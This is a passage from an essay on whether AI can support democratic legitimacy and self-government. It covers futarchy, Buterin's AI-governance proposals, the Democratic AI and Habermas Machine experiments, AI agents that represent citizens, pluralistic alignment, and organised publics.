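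Abiri's main evidence comes from social media. Platforms gave far more people the chance to speak and organise, but the public began to ask why a few companies should set the rules. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board, which works like a court and publishes reasoned opinions on what may stay online. Abiri thinks such bodies can make a company's decisions less arbitrary, but can't justify the company having so much power.

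The comparison with the platforms shows that people can stop accepting a useful service. It is weaker evidence about a benevolent AI, because many people were angry with the platforms over actual harms, such as the misuse of personal data. An AI that did no such harm might provoke much less anger.

Abiri proposes three principles for avoiding a crisis. "Integration" means making the rules in institutions that the public already regards as entitled to make them. Parliament or an agency would publicly adopt and explain the benefits system's rules, and the software company would have to follow them. "Familiarity" means presenting rules and reasons in forms that people know how to use, such as a plain-language rulebook with stable terms and notice of any changes. "Contestation" means that people can have a decision reviewed impartially, within a published time limit, by someone who can correct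 both the decision and the rule behind it. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier paper by Abiri, argues that opacity probably damages legitimacy in both the moral and the sociological sense.

The principles draw on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily when they have had a chance to speak and the authority seems neutral, treats them with respect and explains its reasons. But a bad government can use some of the same methods. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which legal form alone made policies seem more legitimate to people in China, even when the policy censored online speech. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect.

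Abiri also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations hold consultations and appeals that change nothing. The benefits office could give the egg seller a polite hearing, a clear letter and an appeal it never intended to let her win. She might say in a survey that the office had treated her fairly, but she would have no more power over its decision than if it had ignored her.

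## Can AI help a divided public govern itself without ruling it?

The egg seller would have more power over the benefits office if she could help to write its rules. Two kinds of proposal would use AI to help people do this while leaving authority with them. In one, people choose the goals and AI or a market works out how to reach them. In the other, AI helps large numbers of people discuss what to do, and they or their representatives decide. Respondents in the EU budget experiment found it much easier to accept AI when people kept authority than when AI decided alone.

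### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

The best-known version of the division between ends and means predates modern AI. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) argued that democracies often fail to combine what their citizens know, whereas speculative markets do this very well. Under his system, "futarchy", elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and people bet on which policies would raise it.

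Suppose Parliament adopts a welfare index from 0 to 100 that combines income, health, leisure and equality. Somebody proposes that the benefits office pay every claim on the day it arrives and check it afterwards. Two betting markets open. In one, traders buy and sell a contract that pays £1 for each point on the index in ten years, but only if the proposal becomes law. If it doesn't, the exchange cancels every trade and returns the money. In the other, they trade the same contract on the condition that the proposal fails. If the prices settle at £62 with the proposal and £60 without it, traders expect the proposal to raise the index by two points, and it becomes law.

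A trader who knows that fraud would wreck the scheme can profit by selling contracts on it. If she expects an index of 57, she can sell contracts at £62 for an expected profit of £5 each, and her selling pushes the price down. People who know little lose money and eventually stop trading. Hanson points out in his manifesto *Futarchy* that racetrack odds predict results better than racing experts do, and that betting markets consistently beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales.

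AI traders could extend this to thousands of minor regulations that no human would find worth studying. Bad gamblers on horse races soon find out that they are bad, because a race is over in minutes and there is another the same afternoon. But traders betting on same-day payments would have to wait ten years for the welfare index to show whether they were right, and nobody would ever see what the index would have been without the payments.

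Prices can also mislead people about causes. Suppose ministers use the markets only for advice and tend to approve job schemes when they privately expect a recession. Traders will then expect a low index if a scheme goes ahead, even if the scheme would help, because approval suggests a recession is coming. Letting the market decide reduces this problem by making ministers' private knowledge matter less, but it may not remove it completely if traders expect news to arrive before the decision.

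Hanson's *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* also calls for independent agencies to measure the welfare index, with enough duplication and monitoring to deter most corruption, and for courts that can strike down some changes to its definition. These are sensible precautions against cheating, but even an honestly measured index is a proxy. Traders have no reason to consider anything it leaves out, so futarchy has the same problem with incomplete goals as any other optimiser.

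### The engine and the steering wheel

In 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested a similar division of labour, with AI systems replacing the traders. *Vitalik Buterin Proposes AI-Powered Governance With Human Oversight* (2025) reports that he called AI the "engine" and humans the "steering wheel". AI would process large amounts of data and make predictions, and human referees would verify and adjust the results. Buterin was writing mainly about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups whose members vote on how to run them and spend their money. He did not want power to end up in a single AI system.

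A city could use AI to divide a £1 million fund among 1,000 community groups. Several competing AI systems each propose a complete division of the money. A human jury then studies 50 randomly chosen pairs of groups and decides which group in each pair deserves more, and the city adopts the proposal that agrees best with the jury. Since the systems aren't told in advance which pairs the jury will study, each has to predict the jury's judgement on every possible pair. This saves people a lot of time, but the systems learn the jury's prejudices as well as its wisdom, so the choice of jurors becomes the main political question.

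Buterin has since gone further towards delegation to AI. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* reports that he still considers "AI becomes the government" dystopian, but thinks AI could relieve the shortage of human attention that weakens both DAOs and democracies. In February 2026 he proposed personal AI agents that learn from their owners' past actions and vote for them. *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a reply promoting a rival voting system, accepts that turnout is low and power concentrated, but proposes that people cast their own votes, kept secret by cryptography. An agent trained on its owner's past actions would also have difficulty representing her if she were about to change her mind.

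### Central banks

Many elected governments already set a goal and let unelected experts choose how to meet it. Since 1997 the British government has set an inflation target, currently 2%, and a committee of nine at the Bank of England has set interest rates to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write a public letter to the chancellor explaining why. The Treasury can take back control of interest rates in an emergency.

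The record of independent central banks is fairly encouraging. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower average inflation, with no clear difference in growth or unemployment. Independence may not fully explain the lower inflation, since a public that hates inflation is more likely both to create an independent bank and to vote for governments that keep prices stable.

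Central banking is unusually suitable for delegation. Inflation is one number, which a separate statistics office publishes every month, and the bank has only a few tools for changing it. Even so, how it uses them affects people very differently. Raising interest rates from 2% to 5% costs someone with a £200,000 variable-rate mortgage up to £6,000 a year and gives a saver with the same amount up to £6,000 more. The government's target doesn't specify how the bank should weigh the borrower's loss against the saver's gain.

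The goal can also change while the experts pursue it. Congress told the US Federal Reserve to seek maximum employment and stable prices, but did not say how to weigh one against the other. In 2020 it decided to let inflation run moderately above 2% after periods when inflation had been lower. The Federal Reserve abandoned that approach in 2025, after a surge in prices. Its officials were supposed to choose how to pursue the goal, but experience led them to revise what the goal meant.

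### Discovering values by choosing

In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials can't settle their values first and then look for the policy that best serves those values. One of his examples is an official who has to move tenants out of tenements awaiting demolition. The official wants to empty the buildings promptly, find the tenants suitable homes, avoid friction with their new neighbours and rely on persuasion where possible. Ranking these aims wouldn't help much, because the official needs to know how much delay is worth accepting for slightly better homes. That depends on how long the delay is and how bad the homes are.

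Lindblom thought people therefore choose values and policies together. They compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one and find out what they care about by deciding which differences they would accept. They can also agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. American liberals supported larger public pensions to strengthen the welfare state, while some conservatives supported them to reduce unions' demands for private pensions.

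This is a serious problem for futarchy. Parliament would have to decide how to weight health against leisure before seeing the proposals. Suppose the markets then approve a law closing every pub at nine, and MPs realise that they never meant to value health that highly. They can change the weights, as Hanson allows. But if they keep adjusting them until the markets reject the laws they dislike, they are indirectly voting on policies again. If the courts stop them from making these changes, they can't act on what they have learned. The economist Tyler Cowen similarly doubted that values and beliefs "can be so easily separated".

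Lindblom's method favours whatever already exists because it compares only small changes. A country with a deeply unjust pension system might spend fifty years improving it slightly. People can also separate ends from means well enough when nearly everyone agrees on the end, as with flood forecasts. For more contested decisions, Lindblom's argument suggests that AI could instead design several policies, let people see or experience what each one does, and then ask which they prefer.

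### A rule that players voted for

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tried this in a game with real money. Four players received coins in each of ten rounds. In the most unequal version, one got 10 coins and the others got 2 each. Each player decided how much to keep and how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

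Suppose the rich player contributes 5 coins and the others contribute everything they have. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three familiar rules divide it very differently:

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

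Under equal shares, players got back only 0.4 of each coin they contributed, so contributions fell over time. Dividing the fund in proportion to coins contributed encouraged people to give but preserved the original inequality. The last rule rewarded poorer players for their effort, but gave the rich player little reason to contribute.

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted in earlier games. An AI system then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these imitations. New human players tried its rule and a rival, then voted on which to play again. The AI's rule resembled the last one in the table, except that it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. It won 66% of the votes against equal shares, 61% against division by coins contributed and 54.5% against division by fraction,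 though it had no reliable advantage over division by fraction in the most unequal games. It also won 62% against 61 people the researchers had trained for about an hour and paid £2 for every vote they won.

These voters did roughly what Lindblom described. Nobody asked them for a theory of justice, and the rule they chose combined ideas from the political left and right. But the researchers had chosen the game, the players and majority voting, so the AI was searching within a framework they had set.

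The game's rich minority also had an unusual protection, because it could withhold its coins. Koster and colleagues trained another version of the AI on simulated players who cared only about maximising their own coins. It learned to neglect the rich player when coins were unequal, but when humans played under it, the rich players soon stopped contributing and everyone lost. A minority with nothing to withhold, such as people who depend on benefits, could not punish a bad rule in this way. The researchers acknowledge the danger of majority tyranny and suggest building protections for minorities into the objective. They also say their results do not support "AI government" and that elected representatives should remain in charge of putting policies into practice.

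Tacchetti and colleagues describe a later version that didn't need researchers to supply rival rules. It started with a random rule and improved it over about seven cycles of human play, until the rule beat strong human designs. They also warn that people who know a system is learning from them may behave strategically to influence it. They say training on votes gives "only a limited version of democracy", because it overlooks deliberation, institutions and leadership.

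### The Habermas Machine

The most thorough test of AI in deliberation is of the "Habermas Machine", a system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five.

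Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and shows the members the leading drafts. They rank the drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner, which the system uses to produce revised statements for another vote. The process takes about 15 minutes. The simulated election is still subject to Arrow's theorem, but it gives every member's predicted ranking the same weight.

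Tessler and colleagues compared the AI with people by asking one member of each of 75 groups to act as mediator, with instructions and a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. These mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that AI is better than an experienced mediator. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

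Groups were also less divided afterwards. The researchers subtracted the percentage of members on one side of an issue from the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points. One person switching to the larger side in a group of five raises the score by 40, so the average rise is equivalent to about one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. But views also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement had won, so the effect may come from mediation in general and not specifically from AI.

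The system then ran an online citizens' assembly for a group of 200 people that matched the British population on age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics. Over three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The participants heard no expert evidence, and the system can't check facts, so they could have agreed on something false.

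### Does agreement bury the minority?

A statement that everyone can sign may leave out what some people care about most. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The chatbot's rules came from the statements with broad support, so divisive ones were left out.

The Habermas Machine did better than this by one measure. Minorities made up 29% of group members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements, which rose to 36% after the criticisms. But this measure records only how far a statement leans towards "agree" or "disagree", not whether one person's objection survived. Members' own opinions also moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

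*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the Habermas Machine, warns that a system seeking endorsement from very large groups may produce short, bland statements. Almost anyone could endorse "the benefits office should be fair and efficient", but it would not settle a single benefits claim. The essay suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which is easier than checking one summary of 1,000 opinions.

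But suppose 100 of the residents cannot use online forms, one at each table. If every table leaves out its lone objection, the next level will receive 100 statements that don't mention the problem, although it affects a tenth of the residents. The system could pass objections upwards along with the agreed statements. Somebody at the top would then have to deal with them, and the final document would look less like a consensus.

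The participants also never spoke to each other. Privacy lets people be frank without worrying about how they look, but it gives them less chance to build the trust they may need when the policy runs into trouble. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. The philosopher Bernard Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, complains that most digital platforms for participation offer "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools". His project, Democratic Commons, gives AI supporting jobs such as translating, summarising and helping people put their views into words.

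### Agents that speak for citizens

Most people don't have time for even an hour of online discussion about every public decision. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that interview people and then argue on their behalf. In the main experiment, 746 Americans helped divide budgets among AI safety priorities. Each tried three methods in random order: joining a discussion with four AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone.

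Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI, so agents closed about half of the gap between the single AI and taking part in person. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap, a figure from a separate questionnaire, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Participants' own views also changed more when they took part themselves, by an average of 15.4 percentage points of the budget compared with 13.9, so some of the learning that deliberation is supposed to produce was lost.

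Agents also created new inequalities. In 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. They also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on one company's model instead of another's. A citizen who knew this, or could pay for a better model, would have more say. One participant in the human experiment felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

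The other four members of each discussion were AI agents playing invented people, so no participant had to deal with another human's anger or stubbornness. In an earlier experiment, the agents wrote policies on governing groups of AI systems, and they agreed so quickly that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. The researchers switched to dividing a fixed budget to create real disagreement. A government that consulted simulated citizens might therefore find consensus on questions that would divide the public.

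Anthis and colleagues accept much of this and want agents to amplify human input without replacing it. An agent that speaks for a real person is also easier to defend than an invented citizen, because the person can read what it said and correct it. It could be most useful on technical subjects or when confidential information keeps the public out of a discussion, though the person could not check everything the agent learned in that discussion.

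### Living with disagreement

An AI system that serves a divided public needs some way to represent the division. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2024) described three forms of "pluralistic alignment", which means designing AI to reflect many people's values instead of one set. Imagine asking a language model whether the benefits office should publish the names of people it catches cheating:

- An "Overton" pluralistic model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.
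- A "steerable" model can answer faithfully from a chosen point of view, such as that of a civil liberties group.
- A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as the population does. If 60% of people oppose publishing the names, so does the model in 60% of its answers.

The Overton form would help a citizen make up her mind, and the steerable form would help a campaign group write its case. A distributional model could estimate public opinion, but it would be very bad at deciding individual claims, because two people with identical claims would get different decisions. With any of the three, the government would still have to decide whether to publish the names. Sorensen and colleagues also found evidence that the usual training for making models helpful and safe can make their answers less representative of the public.

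Progress since then has been uneven. In 2025, Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues built a test of Overton pluralism from the judgements of about 1,200 Americans. Eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, where 1 would mean that people with every distinct viewpoint felt the answer represented them. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes two years of work with 30 community organisations in Montréal on an AI system that draws public spaces. Local people made thousands of comparisons between images, using criteria drawn from the communities' own ideas, and Mushkani used these comparisons to retrain the system. In a later test, residents preferred the retrained version 700 times and the original 300 times, but expressed no preference 1,100 times.

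An optimiser could report this as a 70% success rate and ignore the neutral answers. Mushkani treats them as a sign of contested values, which a city should record and discuss. In a separate study of Montréal streets, group discussion brought residents closer to agreement on some criteria but did not remove their disagreements.

Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) go further and doubt that agreement is the right aim. They reject the assumption that rational people would come to share the same values given enough time and information. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, which holds together because people keep mending the seams. They therefore argue that AI systems should learn what is appropriate in each setting, let communities adapt them, change as norms do, and answer to several centres of authority.

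Some voting methods already manage disagreement in this way. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) reports that fairer voting methods, which the Swiss city of Aarau and several Polish cities have adopted, produce more winning projects and represent more voters. One such method gives every voter an equal share of the money. If 1,000 people decide how to spend £100,000 and 600 of them want only road repairs, an ordinary majority vote could put everything into roads. With equal shares, the other 400 control £40,000 and can fund a playground without the two groups having to agree about what matters most.

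A public budget is easy to divide, but a country can't both publish the names of benefit cheats and keep them secret. Local variation can also protect injustice. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas could have described segregated schools as a local norm, and the federal court was right to overrule him. Leibo and colleagues' approach therefore needs some common rights that no community may opt out of, and people will also disagree about those rights.

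### Organised publics

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han (2025) think that much of this research is based on a mistaken picture of democracy. In their view, democracy depends more on lasting, organised groups such as parties, unions and social movements than on well-run discussions between individuals. People form their interests inside these groups and learn to compromise because they expect to meet the same allies and opponents again. Losers accept defeat if they have a reasonable chance of winning later, which a randomly selected assembly that disbands after three sessions can't give them. Farrell and Han, like Mouffe, regard conflict over power as a permanent part of politics.

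One example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres, Black barbershops and hundreds of childcare centres. In 2022 it was preparing a campaign for new social legislation when the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, but many Muslim and rural members supported the ruling. The coalition held together because its organisers had spent years meeting for four hours every other Monday and negotiating over what each group needed. In 2023 it helped pass a large package of social programmes through a state senate with a one-seat majority.

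Both sides of this argument cite the reform of the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors, patients and donors' families fought over whether to favour people who would live longest or people who had waited longest, and eventually reached a compromise that most could accept. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* says the only serious limitation of the process was that it took 20 years. Farrell and Han, who say it took ten, think the long struggle turned the people involved into a community able to accept the result. An AI mediator might have written a similar compromise in an afternoon, but the losers would have had less reason to accept it. But patients were dying while the argument continued, so some of the delay did serious harm.

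Organised groups also have serious faults. Farrell and Han acknowledge that civic associations helped the Nazis rise in Weimar Germany. The most organised interests are often the richest, such as the industries that dominated the comments on American air pollution rules. Random selection can reach people like the egg seller, who has no lobbyist and may never have attended a political meeting.

Ireland has shown that the two approaches can work together. In 2017 an assembly of randomly chosen citizens heard expert evidence on abortion and recommended ending the constitutional ban. A parliamentary committee examined the proposal, organised campaigns fought over it, and 66% of voters approved the change in a referendum in 2018. The assembly helped politicians take up a subject they had avoided for decades, but voters made the final decision.

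Farrell and Han regard the Habermas Machine as new, and suggest that it might help members of an organised public find common purposes. For example, a claimants' association could use it to find out which complaints its members would press together, then send them to the benefits office. If the office refused, the association would still need members to turn up to the next meeting.
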